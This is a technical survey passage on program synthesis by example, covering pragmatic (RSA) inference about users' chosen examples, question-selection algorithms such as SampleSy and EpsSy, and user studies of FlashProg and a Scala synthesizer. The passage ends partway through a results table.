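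The indicator in Bayes' rule for programs is 1 for every consistent program. The size principle replaces this 1 with 1/|h|. The right choice depends on where the examples came from. If a clerk takes ten expense claims from the top of a pile and marks each one "pay" or "refuse", the policy did not affect which claims were in the pile, so the indicator is correct. If the clerk instead picks ten claims from those payable under the policy, a narrow policy deserves extra weight. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum calls the indicator version "weak Bayes" and considers it natural when the learner or a random process picks the items to label.

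Random sampling still doesn't account for how teachers choose examples. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compare two sets of examples for "even numbers" in *Showing versus Doing*, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Random draws with replacement are equally likely to produce either set, but a teacher would choose the second because a learner who saw only 2s would probably think the rule was "the number 2".

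### Modelling the user as a speaker

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, modelled this kind of choice with rational speech acts (RSA), a theory of conversation that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. The user is the "speaker" and the synthesizer is the "listener". The calculation has three steps:

- The literal listener L₀ gives equal probability to every program consistent with the example u: L₀(h | u) = 1/(number of programs that fit u), or 0 if h does not fit.
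- The speaker S₁ prefers examples that would lead the literal listener to the intended program: S₁(u | h) = L₀(h | u) / Σ L₀(h | u′), where the sum runs over all the examples u′ that the user could have given.
- The pragmatic listener L₁ works backwards from the speaker: L₁(h | u) = S₁(u | h) / Σ S₁(u | h′), where the sum runs over all programs h′.

Either listener can also include a prior, as in Bayes' rule.

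Suppose rule A accepts only 1, rule B accepts 1 and 2, and rule C accepts 1, 2 and 3. The user can show any number that the intended rule accepts. The literal listener's probabilities are as follows.

| Example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule accepts 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The rule accepts 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The rule accepts 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The user shows 2, so the literal listener gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each. To get the speaker's probabilities, we divide each column by its total. Column B sums to 5/6, so a speaker with B in mind shows 2 with probability (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5. Column C sums to 11/6, so a speaker with C in mind shows 2 with probability 3/11 and 3 with probability 6/11. The pragmatic listener normalizes 3/5 and 3/11, which gives B a probability of 0.69 and C 0.31. B is more likely because a user with C in mind would probably have shown 3, which only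 C accepts.

*Showing versus Doing* gives a more general formula for the speaker, here a teacher, whose probability of choosing an example u to convey a rule h is proportional to L₀(h | u)^α. α controls how strongly the teacher prefers informative examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the numbers the rule accepts, which gives the size principle again. The same example therefore supports quite different conclusions depending on α.

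| How the user came to show 2 | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Took a number without regard to the rule and checked it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drew at random from the numbers the rule accepts (α = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Preferred informative examples (α = 1) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Preferred them more strongly (α = 2) | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The result also depends on what other examples the user could have given. If the interface lets users give numbers that the rule rejects, someone with B in mind could have shown that B rejects 3. That option makes 2 a less likely choice under B, so B's probability at α = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58.

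When the user gives several examples, Pu and colleagues multiply the speaker's probabilities one example at a time, recalculating the literal listener's probabilities after each. If the user in the α = 1 case shows 2 a second time, the literal listener's probabilities don't change, but the pragmatic listener's probability for B rises to 0.81, because a user with C in mind would probably have shown 3 next.

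### Experiments with people

The 2020 study by Pu and colleagues tested the model on 48 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw ten patterns of coloured chickens and pigs surrounded by pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. For each pattern, they placed a few symbols on an empty grid to get a "robot" to recreate it, and the robot showed its best guess after every symbol. The hypothesis space held 17,976 distinct patterns. Each participant worked with two robots, one using the literal listener and the other using the pragmatic listener.

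Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. They explained that with the literal robot they had to place pebbles around the outside to show where a pattern ended, while the pragmatic robot could often infer the size from the corners. A listener that expects informative examples often doesn't need the outside points counted in a rectangle's teaching dimension.

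Part of this benefit may come from a simple preference for small patterns. The researchers built another listener with a hand-written prior that favoured patterns with fewer animals. When the model speaker S₁ chose the examples, this listener needed an average of 3.8 symbols, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic listener. The pragmatic listener did slightly better without a hand-written prior, but S₁ is exactly the kind of speaker it was designed for.

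Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, studied a more practical kind of program, the regular expression (regex), which is a compact pattern for text. For example, 1\*0{1} matches any number of 1s followed by a single 0. The hypothesis space contained 350 regexes for strings of 0s and 1s. Thirty participants, mostly graduate students, each tried to convey four regexes to both a literal and a pragmatic robot. Half could only give strings the regex matches, and the other half could also give strings it doesn't match.

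| Examples allowed | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 29 of 60 tasks (48%) | 57 of 60 tasks (95%) |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 58 of 60 tasks (97%) | 59 of 60 tasks (98%) |

Matching strings can never rule out a regex broader than the intended one. For example, [01]\* matches every string of 0s and 1s, so it is consistent with any matching strings the user gives. When participants could show the literal robot only matching strings, they ran out of strings to show in 23% of tasks. Non-matching strings solved this problem, but participants found them harder to think of. Across both groups, the median number of examples was two with the pragmatic robot and five with the literal one.

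The literal robot was a weak baseline because it chose at random among the consistent regexes. The researchers could not use the usual preference for short programs, since it would have selected [01]\* every time users gave only matching strings. The study therefore shows that pragmatic reasoning is much better than no ranking, but not how it would compare with a ranking learned from past tasks, like the one Singh and Gulwani developed for Flash Fill.

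### Replacing the calculation with a ranking

The exact calculation compares every program with every other program on every possible example, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of programs. With 350 regexes and 2,000 strings, it takes about 245 million steps. In their 2024 paper, Pu and colleagues ran this slow calculation in advance. They used the model speaker to choose examples for each program, recorded how the pragmatic listener ranked the programs consistent with those examples, and combined the rankings into one global order. When a user gives examples, the system only has to find the consistent programs and return the one ranked highest in that order.

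They proved that this shortcut is exact when the user gives a single example. The RSA calculation only multiplies whole rows or columns of the table by constants. For a given example, the row's constant is the same for every program, so only the column constants affect the order. Whichever number the user shows, A ranks above B and B above C, and B is always 2.2 times as probable as C if both fit. With one example, then, reasoning about the user's choice produces a fixed order of programs, as Flash Fill's ranking does, but this order comes from the hypothesis space and the possible examples instead of from past tasks.

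Such an order may not help much with a spreadsheet. Suppose the candidates for the address column are "text between the first and second comma", "third alphabetic token" and "print Cambridge on every row", and the user could have filled in any of the four rows. After the Cambridge row, the pragmatic listener gives the two extraction rules a probability of 0.35 each and the constant 0.30. The constant scores slightly lower because a user who wanted it could have shown it more clearly on any other row. But the two extraction rules remain tied, so the system still needs another basis for preferring the comma rule.

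When the user gives several examples, the order of two programs can depend on which examples they chose, so no single ranking can reproduce every case. The researchers tried two ways to build an approximate ranking. One starts with a random order and repeatedly swaps pairs that disagree with a recorded ranking. The other trains a small neural network to score programs. They then replayed examples that participants had given in the two earlier studies and got the following success rates.

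| Task and original robot | Literal listener | Swapping | Neural network | Exact RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, literal robot | 64% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Grid patterns, pragmatic robot | 15% | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| Regexes, literal robot | 28% | 82% | 35% | 88% |
| Regexes, pragmatic robot | 13% | 68% | 28% | 82% |

The best ranking came close to exact RSA on both tasks and ran more than 100 times faster, but a different method produced it on each task. The literal listener scored low partly because of the replay method, since many sessions ended after a few examples, when the pragmatic robot had already succeeded. In a live test with 3,500 regexes, eight participants succeeded 94% of the time with the swapping method's ranking and 66% with a literal listener.

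This method still requires a list of all the programs. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) avoids this with PRAX, a method that trains two small language models, one to write examples for a regex and one to write a regex from examples. Both models first train on randomly chosen examples. In each later round, the example writer proposes candidate examples for a regex, and the regex writer proposes rival regexes. PRAX applies the RSA calculation to this small sample, keeps the most informative example, and uses the results to train both models further.

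Eleven participants then tried to convey regexes from a much richer language, with up to ten examples each. PRAX found the right regex in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for the model trained only on random examples. A model fine-tuned on examples that people had written for 400 regexes reached 59%, and its difference from PRAX was within the margin of error. The researchers used human examples for PRAX only to choose the best training round.

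In one session, a user gave a 4 followed by a long run of As. The model without pragmatic training inferred "4, then one or more As", while PRAX correctly inferred "4, then two or more As". A user who wanted to allow a single A would probably have shown "4A". PRAX chose the broader rule in another session, where all the examples began with As or Bs. It correctly allowed any capital letter, while the other model allowed only A or B.

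### Applying the idea to language models

Work on larger language models has mostly applied pragmatic reasoning to instructions in words. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, had a language model write ten candidate programs for an instruction, then write a new instruction describing each candidate. These new instructions stand for what the user might have said if they had wanted that program. For candidates cᵢ and cⱼ, with the original instruction I₀ and the generated instructions Iᵢ and Iⱼ, the method, CodeRSA, calculates

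Δᵢⱼ = [log P(cᵢ | I₀) − log P(cᵢ | Iⱼ)] − [log P(cⱼ | I₀) − log P(cⱼ | Iᵢ)].

If Δᵢⱼ is positive, the original instruction favours cᵢ more distinctively than cⱼ, so cᵢ wins the comparison. A candidate's final score combines the share of comparisons it wins with its average log-probability under all eleven instructions.

CodeRSA chose correct programs more often than three other selection methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With the Qwen2.5-7B model on the HumanEval+ benchmark, it chose correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for choosing the program the model found most probable and 49.5% for choosing at random. In a timing test, it took 3.16 seconds per problem, while the most-probable-program method took 0.22 seconds. The gains tended to be smaller for the stronger of the four models, all of which date from 2024.

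Applying RSA directly to the same ten candidates did worse than CodeRSA. Many of the generated instructions are paraphrases of each other, and the direct calculation counts each as a separate thing the user could have said. A list of possible input rows doesn't have this problem. Cao and colleagues also note that an earlier attempt at pragmatic reasoning for spreadsheet formulas had negative results.

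Like PRAX, *PragReST* (2026) trains the reasoning into the language model. The model generates its own problems about implied meaning, filters out the poor ones, and learns to reason about what the speaker could have said instead. It studies language understanding, so it does not test whether a model can draw the right conclusions from a user's choice of input and output examples.

### When the user takes the first row at hand

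If a user fills in the top cell of a column only because it is at the top, their choice of cell carries no information about the program they want. The right likelihood is then the indicator, which is 1 if a program is consistent with the example and 0 otherwise. A system that assumes the user chose the cell to be informative will draw unsupported conclusions about the program.

The error can grow with each example. Suppose the first five rows of a sheet all contain 2, and the user marks each as accepted. At α = 1, the pragmatic listener raises the probability of B over C to 97%, because it assumes that a user with C in mind would have shown a 3 by now. The correct probability is still 50%. Even if past tasks had made C ten times as plausible as B, the pragmatic listener would now rank B above C.

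People in the studies chose better examples than random selection would. With the literal robot in the 2020 grid experiment, they needed far fewer symbols than a simulated speaker that picked consistent examples at random. With the pragmatic robot, they were statistically indistinguishable from the model speaker in efficiency. But Pu and colleagues had asked participants for a few "strategically placed" symbols, which effectively told them to be informative. They also did not report how the pragmatic robot performed with the random speaker, the combination closest to a careless user.

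Participants in all these studies had a complete target in front of them and saw the system's guess after each example. They could therefore choose the next example to correct a visible mistake, which is easier than choosing a good first example. Even so, Vaithilingam and colleagues observed four participants listing as many matching strings as they could without looking at the robot's guesses. Six participants wanted to repeat an example when the literal robot kept failing, and one said this was for emphasis. The pragmatic model would treat the repetition as a sign that the user had nothing else to show. No participants worked on their own spreadsheets, where people need the rows filled in and may not be thinking about teaching the system.

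*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) studies a related setting, where a robot infers a person's objective from their behaviour. A "literal" person pursues the objective, while a "pedagogic" one acts to teach it to the robot. The paper proves that a robot does worse when it wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic than when it wrongly assumes the person is literal. This is a reason for designers to start by assuming a literal user when they don't know which kind to expect.

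The rows a user fills in give a spreadsheet system some evidence of whether the user chose those examples deliberately. If the user fills in rows one to three in order, their position is enough to explain the choice. If the user skips to row 37 and fills in an address with an unusual format, the choice is much more likely to be deliberate, so the system has better reason to favor the programs that this row would single out.

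## SampleSy: choosing the question that separates the remaining programs

In interactive synthesis, the system chooses which input to ask about, so it doesn't have to work out why the user filled in a particular row. It finds a distinguishing input, one on which the remaining programs disagree, and asks the user for the right output. It then discards every program that gives a different output and repeats until the remaining programs agree. SampleSy, which researchers at Peking University published in 2020, chooses these inputs so that the user answers few questions.

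*Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) makes the practical case for asking the user questions, which is that a user who isn't prompted may stop before the system has found the right program. The paper quotes the Excel author John Walkenbach, who expected many users to look at a few filled cells and assume that the rest were right.

### From oracles to users

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version of the loop. The system builds short, loop-free programs from a library of components. It finds a program consistent with the examples so far, then searches for another consistent program and an input on which the two differ. The oracle gives the right output for that input, which eliminates at least one of them. The system was used, among other things, to recover a readable version of malware that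 its writers had deliberately scrambled. The scrambled program can act as the oracle there, because the system can run it on any input. Lecture slides from Purdue University add a separate verifier that checks the result after the loop, since it may not be possible to build the right program from the library.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a family of such methods as dialogues between a learner and an oracle. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the oracle examines a complete candidate program and either accepts it or returns an input on which it fails. Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye (2021) illustrate this with a program that finds the largest item in a list, where a formula defines the correct result. Spreadsheet users have no such formula, and most people find it hard to judge whether a program is correct, so an interactive system asks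 them only what the output should be for one input. Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle always answers correctly, and SampleSy was tested under the same assumption.

### Nine programs

*Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SampleSy, starts with a very small language. Each program takes two integers, x and y. It either returns 0, x or y, or compares two of these three values and returns x if the first is no larger than the second and y otherwise. This gives nine programs that behave differently. The table shows their outputs on four inputs, written as (x, y).

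| Program | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| y | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| if 0 ≤ x then x else y | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| if 0 ≤ y then x else y | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| if x ≤ 0 then x else y | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| if y ≤ 0 then x else y | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| if x ≤ y then x else y | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| if y ≤ x then x else y | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

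Suppose the user wants the smaller of the two numbers, "if x ≤ y then x else y". The system asks about (1, 2), which splits the nine programs into groups of one, four and four. The user answers 1, which leaves four programs. If the system then asks about (2, 1), the answer is again 1, and only the intended program remains.

A system that only asked about inputs of the form (0, i), with i zero or more, would never finish, because the intended program and five others, including the constant 0, all return 0 on those inputs.

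The question (2, 1) worked well here partly by luck. If the user had wanted one of the other three programs, the answer would have been 2, and the system could have needed two more questions. Asking about (−2, −1) instead splits the four programs into two pairs, so one more question always identifies the right program. If the four are equally likely, this takes an average of 3 questions in total, compared with 3.25 when the system asks about (2, 1) and then chooses the best possible follow-up questions.

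### Scoring a question

SampleSy uses a criterion called minimax branch, which looks at the least helpful answer the user could give. For each question q, it adds up the prior probabilities of the programs that would survive each possible answer a, and it chooses

q = argmin over questions (max over answers a of w(programs that survive a)),

where w is the total probability. For (1, 2), the worst case leaves four of the nine programs. No question does better.

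The other common criterion is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the intended program, measured in bits. Because each program gives exactly one output for an input, this equals the uncertainty about the answer:

information gain = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the total probability of the programs that output a. If all nine programs are equally likely, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The question (1, 2) leaves 2 bits with probability 8/9 and none with probability 1/9, so it is worth 3.17 − 1.78 = 1.39 bits. Even the least helpful answer is worth log₂(9/4) = 1.17 bits. Minimax branch maximizes this guaranteed amount, while information gain maximizes the average.

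The two criteria can disagree when many outputs are possible. Suppose ten equally likely programs remain. One row of the spreadsheet splits them five and five, which gives 1 bit of information. On another row, six programs produce the same output and the other four each produce a different one. That row gives 1.77 bits on average but only 0.74 bits in the worst case. Information gain selects the second row, and minimax branch selects the even split.

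Both criteria are greedy, since they pick the best next question without planning later ones. Ji and colleagues prove that finding the plan with the fewest expected questions is NP-hard because it is equivalent to building an optimal decision tree. Minimax branch comes within some factor of the optimum, and that factor depends on the logarithm of the number of programs.

### Working from a sample

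Even the greedy choice takes a lot of computation to find exactly. With 32-bit integers, the nine-program example has 2⁶⁴ possible questions and 2³² possible answers, so checking every combination would take 9 × 2⁹⁶ steps. SampleSy instead draws a small sample of the remaining programs and finds the best question for that sample.

The sample has to follow the prior, or the system will waste questions on unlikely programs. Ji and colleagues' sampler, VSampler, works on the compact form of the version space without listing the programs. It calculates the total probability of each branch, then chooses branches in proportion to those totals. The nine programs in the small language can be written in twelve ways, because three of the conditionals, such as the one that begins "if 0 ≤ 0", always return x. Suppose the twelve are equally likely and the user has shown that (0, 1) gives 0. Nine of the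 twelve remain, and seven of those are conditionals, so VSampler picks the conditional branch with probability 7/9. It then picks a comparison whose left side equals 0 and whose right side equals 1 on this input with probability 2/7, and picks x over the constant 0 for the left side with probability 1/2. Multiplying these gives "if x ≤ y then x else y" a probability of 1/9, which is correct because the nine remaining ways are equally likely.

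To find the best question, SampleSy uses an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. It uses the solver to find an input on which at most t sampled programs agree, with a binary search for the smallest possible t. If the sample is "0", "y" and "if 0 ≤ y then x else y", the solver can return x = −1, y = 1, for which all three programs give different outputs. A separate process uses a solver to check whether any two remaining programs disagree on any available input. The sampling and this check run in the background while the user is thinking, and SampleSy limits the sample size so that choosing a question takes no more than two seconds.

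SampleSy needs only a small sample of programs. With at most 20, it needed only 3.6% more questions on program-repair tasks than with up to 5,000, and 0.5% more on text tasks. But with only two, it needed 50% more questions on the hardest 30% of the repair tasks.

The solver remains a bottleneck when the language has complicated operations. In 2023, Ji, Xiong and two colleagues introduced LearnSy, which treats the behaviour of these operations as simple random events so that it can estimate each question's score without solving a difficult optimization problem. On interactive tasks, LearnSy performed about as well as existing methods, ran faster and worked with more languages. It also reduced the running time of automatic counterexample-guided synthesizers by up to 43%.

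### Accepting a small risk of error

SampleSy keeps asking questions until the remaining programs no longer disagree, which took up to 18 questions in the tests. Its companion algorithm, EpsSy, asks fewer by accepting a small chance of returning the wrong program. EpsSy gets a recommended program from an ordinary synthesizer and then tries to refute it.

A good challenge is an input on which many of the sampled programs disagree with the recommendation. Suppose the recommendation is "y" and the sample also contains "0", "x" and the three conditionals that compare 0 ≤ x, x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0. On (0, −1), "y" returns −1 and the other five programs return 0. This is the strongest test of "y", but the answer 0 would eliminate only "y". On (−1, 1), only three of the other five programs disagree with "y", but every possible answer eliminates at least three of the six. EpsSy chooses (−1, 1) because it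 requires only that at least half of the other programs disagree with the recommendation, and then picks the input that eliminates the most programs in the worst case.

A wrong recommendation should survive one such challenge about half the time, and five in a row about 3% of the time. By default, EpsSy stops once a recommendation has survived five challenges. It also stops if nearly all the sampled programs behave identically. In the tests, it returned a wrong program in 0.60% of runs, but this is an experimental result. A proven error rate of 5% in sessions of up to 18 questions would require a recommendation to survive 17 challenges.

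### How many questions the methods needed

Ji and colleagues tested the methods on 16 tasks from program repair and 150 text tasks, many of them from spreadsheet forums. Their baseline was to ask about randomly chosen distinguishing inputs, as earlier interactive systems did. The table gives the average number of questions.

| Method | Program repair | Text | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing input | 13.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
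| SampleSy | 7.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| EpsSy | 6.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Random selection needed over five more questions than SampleSy on the average repair task, but less than one more on the average text task. The paper reports that random selection used 38.5% more questions on repair tasks, although these averages imply 76%. The text tasks needed fewer questions despite having far more programs, typically about 10²⁵ compared with 10⁸. One likely reason is that the system could ask only about the rows supplied with each text task, 46 on average, so it did not have to separate programs that agreed on all of them. In the repair tasks, it could ask about any input.

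A simulated user answered every question correctly after a delay of one minute. A person who answered in five seconds would give the background processes much less time. The questions would probably be almost as good, since 20 sampled programs work nearly as well as 5,000, but the check for remaining disagreements might not finish in time.

### Significant questions

Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues at Microsoft independently developed a similar method in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020). They choose questions by information gain, which they summarize as asking the question "about which we know the least". In one of their examples, three equally likely programs return "1", "1" and "11" on the text "foo1bar11baz", so asking about this text gives 0.9 bits of information. On "fooabar-1baz", the programs return "a", "1" and "-1", so asking about it gives 1.6 bits.

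The sample combines the top-ranked programs with others chosen at random. The system also samples the inputs, because a real dataset may have tens of thousands of rows. It groups rows that look alike, or rows for which the top program's outputs look alike, and considers a few from each group. An unusual output can reveal a row worth asking about, for instance when a program that extracts years returns four digits for most rows but something else for one.

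They tested several versions on 791 tasks. In the baseline, the system asked nothing, and a simulated user found the first wrong output and corrected it. "Confirmations" in the table are questions for which the system's best program already had the right answer. "Missed errors" are cases where the system had no more questions but its program was still wrong, so the user had to find the mistake.

| How the system chose rows to consider | Tasks solved within 3 examples | Confirmations | Missed errors |
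|---|---|---|---|
| User finds the errors | 109 | 0 | 4,840 |
| Random sample, often every row | 110 | 5,082 | 3 |
| Groups of similar inputs | 609 | 724 | 158 |
| Groups of similar outputs | 690 | 276 | 193 |
| Both kinds of group | 597 | 783 | 139 |

When the system considered nearly every row, it missed almost no errors, but the user had to confirm thousands of outputs that were already right. Grouping the rows by output removed about 95% of these confirmations but missed 190 more errors. Tiwari and colleagues consider a missed error worse than having to confirm a correct output, because the user must search for the error, but they warn that repeated confirmations irritate people and make them distrust the system. A confirmation can still help the system by eliminating rival programs. The median time per round was 0.8 seconds and the mean was 1.3 seconds.

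### How much a good prior saves

A balanced yes-or-no question halves the number of equally likely programs. Singling out one of 10²⁰ equally likely programs that all behave differently therefore takes log₂ 10²⁰ ≈ 66 bits, or about 66 such questions, which is more than a spreadsheet user is likely to answer.

Now suppose that a ranking learned from past tasks gives the top program a probability of 70%, divides 25% equally among the next 100, and spreads the last 5% over the rest. The uncertainty is then

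0.70 × log₂(1/0.70) + 0.25 × log₂(100/0.25) + 0.05 × log₂(10²⁰/0.05) ≈ 6.1 bits.

The average falls from 66 ideal questions to about six. More than half of those six come from the 5% tail, although the intended program is rarely in that tail. When it is, identifying it takes about 71 bits, slightly more than with no ranking.

A good prior also changes which question is best. Xiong, one of SampleSy's developers, illustrates this in the slides *交互式程序综合中的问题选择* with programs of the form "x > k", where k is a whole number from 0 to 999. If all 1,000 programs are equally likely, the system should first ask about x = 500 and continue with binary search, which takes nine or ten questions. If "x > 0" has a probability of 0.5005 and each of the others 0.0005, the system should first ask about x = 1. That question identifies the program half the time, which reduces the average number of questions to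 about six.

Chan and Cotterell give a bound for a particular intended program. If its prior probability is p, every answer is worth at least γ bits, and the system stops once a program has more than half of the total probability, then the number of questions is at most

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and p is at most one half. With γ = 1, this allows 66 questions for a prior of 10⁻²⁰, nine for a prior of one in a thousand, and three for one in ten. Here p counts all the programs that behave like the intended one on the inputs under consideration, so many different ways of writing the same rule add to its prior.

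In experiments, the prior affected SampleSy less than these calculations suggest. Ji and colleagues' default prior favours short programs. When they gave all programs equal probability instead, the average number of questions rose from 7.4 to 9.9 on repair tasks and fell slightly on text tasks, from 3.46 to 3.33. SampleSy cannot benefit fully from a good prior because it has to eliminate every rival program, however unlikely.

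A prior can also incorporate what the user has said about the task. *Question Selection for Multi-Modal Code Search Synthesis using Probabilistic Version Spaces* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches Java code for a pattern. The user marks an example and describes the pattern in words, and a language model estimates which pieces of code are relevant to the description. On 44 tasks, this reduced the average number of question rounds from 4.5 to 3.68. The tool generates candidates from the marked example, so the language model affects only their probabilities.

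### When to stop

In another of Xiong's examples, four programs remain, one with a probability of 99.7% and three with 0.1% each. SampleSy would ask two more questions to rule out the unlikely ones. If each takes the user ten seconds to answer, the 20 seconds are worthwhile only if a wrong program would waste more than 20/0.003 seconds, or nearly two hours. That could be true of a payroll file but not of a mailing list.

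EpsSy could stop here. Chan and Cotterell's rule would also stop, but it would do the same if the leading program had only 51%. Under that rule, the system returns a wrong program exactly when some program with a higher prior than the intended one fits all the answers. Tiwari and colleagues stop when the top-ranked programs agree on the most uncertain input. This check is quicker than computing the total uncertainty but can overlook lower-ranked programs. Le and colleagues' system scores every possible question by how much ambiguity it would resolve and asks a question only if its score passes a threshold.

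Even SampleSy's strict rule guarantees agreement only on the inputs it can ask about. On the four-row address column, for example, it could stop with both comma rules still in the version space and return either one. Ji and colleagues limited the text tasks to the supplied rows because they saw no need to process others. That limit is reasonable for filling a column once, but not for a formula that will also process new rows.

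Chan and Cotterell extend the guarantee to new inputs by drawing the available questions at random from the same source as future data. If the returned program agrees with the intended one on all N of these inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs is at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where p is the prior probability of the returned program itself. With N = 1,000, p = one in a million and δ = 5%, the limit is 1.7%. The user does not have to label all 1,000 inputs, since a few answers may be enough to identify which group of programs is right. But the limit applies only if the system has found the right group, and it says nothing about data from a new source. Using more inputs makes the limit tighter, but it also separates programs that previously counted as the same, so the system may need more questions.

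Asking about inputs on which the remaining programs disagree cannot reveal an error that they all share. Tiwari and colleagues describe a user who turns "12 in" into "12" in a column that also contains "30 cm". Nearly every candidate program will return "30" for that row, so asking about it has an information gain close to zero. Yet the user may want a length in inches, which none of those programs would produce. Their system can still pick out the row because it looks different from the others, and asking about it lets the user say that they want inches.

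## FlashProg and Socrates: questions tested on people

Researchers tested SampleSy and similar methods with simulated users who answered every question correctly. Tiwari and colleagues left to future work how their questions affect people's confidence and mental effort. Real users misread questions, mistype answers and ignore features they see no use for, so the method that needs the fewest questions in simulation may not be the best in practice. The developers of FlashProg (2015) and Socrates (2026) studied how people used their tools.

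### FlashProg: browsing programs and answering questions

FlashProg extracts tables from text files, web pages and spreadsheets. The user highlights a few pieces of a document, such as a name and a phone number, and the system highlights the matching pieces elsewhere and copies them into a table. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) gave FlashProg two ways to handle ambiguity, because they saw users' lack of confidence in the results as a main obstacle to such tools.

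Simply showing people the code had not worked well. Microsoft added extraction by example to PowerShell, its scripting tool, and expert users complained that they couldn't see what it was doing. When Microsoft added an option to display the top-ranked program, one expert replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

The first of FlashProg's two methods, program navigation, describes the program in English and lets the user replace one part at a time. Hand-written templates turn the code into phrases, so a program that takes everything from the first to the last character of line 1 (counting from 0) becomes "extract the second line". When the user clicks on a part, FlashProg shows the five highest-ranked alternatives, which it can find quickly because, like Flash Fill, it stores the candidates for each part separately. A number beside each alternative shows how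 many highlights it would add or remove, and the user can hover over an alternative to preview the result.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to extract each paper's authors from a bibliography. The system's first program stops at the end of the first capitalized word on the second line, which is right only for the record the user highlighted. The first alternative stops at the full stop after a capitalized word, and the preview shows that this works. The user doesn't have to understand the rule, which the researchers admit isn't obvious even to a programmer.

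The second method, conversational clarification, asks the user about places where programs disagree. FlashProg makes ten rival programs by replacing parts of the top-ranked program with alternatives. It then finds the first place in the document where a rival gives a different result and asks what to highlight there. In the bibliography, the choices might be "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. FlashProg adds the answer as a new example and searches for programs again. Unlike SampleSy, it doesn't try to find the question that would eliminate the most programs, but in the study it never needed more than five rounds for any one field. Because there are only ten rivals, the choices may not include the right answer, but the user can then highlight it by hand.

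### How 29 people used FlashProg

Twenty-nine people completed the study, all but one with some programming experience. Each extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results for "chair" and a log of bioinformatics experiments. They used a different interface for each file: plain highlighting, highlighting with program navigation, or highlighting with clarification. Three groups used the interfaces in different orders. The researchers chose in advance 31 values that needed particular attention and counted how many each participant got wrong.

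| | Program navigation | Conversational clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with plain highlighting | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
| Participants who used it when available | 13 (45%) | 27 (93%) |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Participants who rated it the more useful of the two | 4 | 15 |

Neither method made a significant difference to completion time. Mayer and colleagues describe both reductions in errors as significant, but the result for program navigation does not meet the usual threshold of p = 0.05. It is also unclear how navigation could have reduced errors, since nine of the 13 people who opened the program view did not report using the list of alternatives. The researchers suggest that people may just have looked at the screen for longer and caught more mistakes.

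The preference for clarification surprised the researchers because PowerShell users had asked to see the program. Their explanation is that program navigation helps only after the user has noticed a mistake, while clarification points out doubtful places automatically. Participants felt somewhat more confident in their results after using clarification (p = 0.07), but neither method made them significantly more willing to trust the program on other files.

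More than 50 other people started the study but quit before finishing the last task. The error counts include the tasks they completed, but the ratings come only from people who finished the study, and they may have liked the tool more than those who quit.

### Feedback on parts of a program

As a third option, a programmer who can read the code can tell the system which parts to keep. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, built a synthesizer for the programming language Scala that accepts three instructions about a sequence of operations: never use it, always use it, or always begin with it. The synthesizer also shows the value each step of a candidate program produces.

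In the main example, a programmer wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. The programmer gives a long string whose answer is "bd", but the string also ends in "bd", so the system proposes taking the last two characters. To rule this out with examples alone, the programmer has to invent a string that doesn't end in its most frequent pair. With feedback on the code, they can ban the operation that takes characters from the end, which eliminates every program that uses it.

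Examples can't rule out some operations. Reversing a list twice has no effect, for instance, so a program that does this always gives the same outputs as one that doesn't. This makes no difference to a spreadsheet user who never sees the program, but a programmer may have to read and maintain it. On one task in the study, 10 of the 11 developers who could use only examples accepted a program that worked but wasn't the intended one. In many cases, the difference was a useless step. Another developer complained that the system "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do".

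The study divided 32 developers into three groups, each with a different form of feedback. Only eight of the developers had used Scala before. The ranges in the table cover the medians for three tasks.

| Feedback allowed | Seconds per round | Rounds | Accepted programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 | 2–4 | 28 of 32 |
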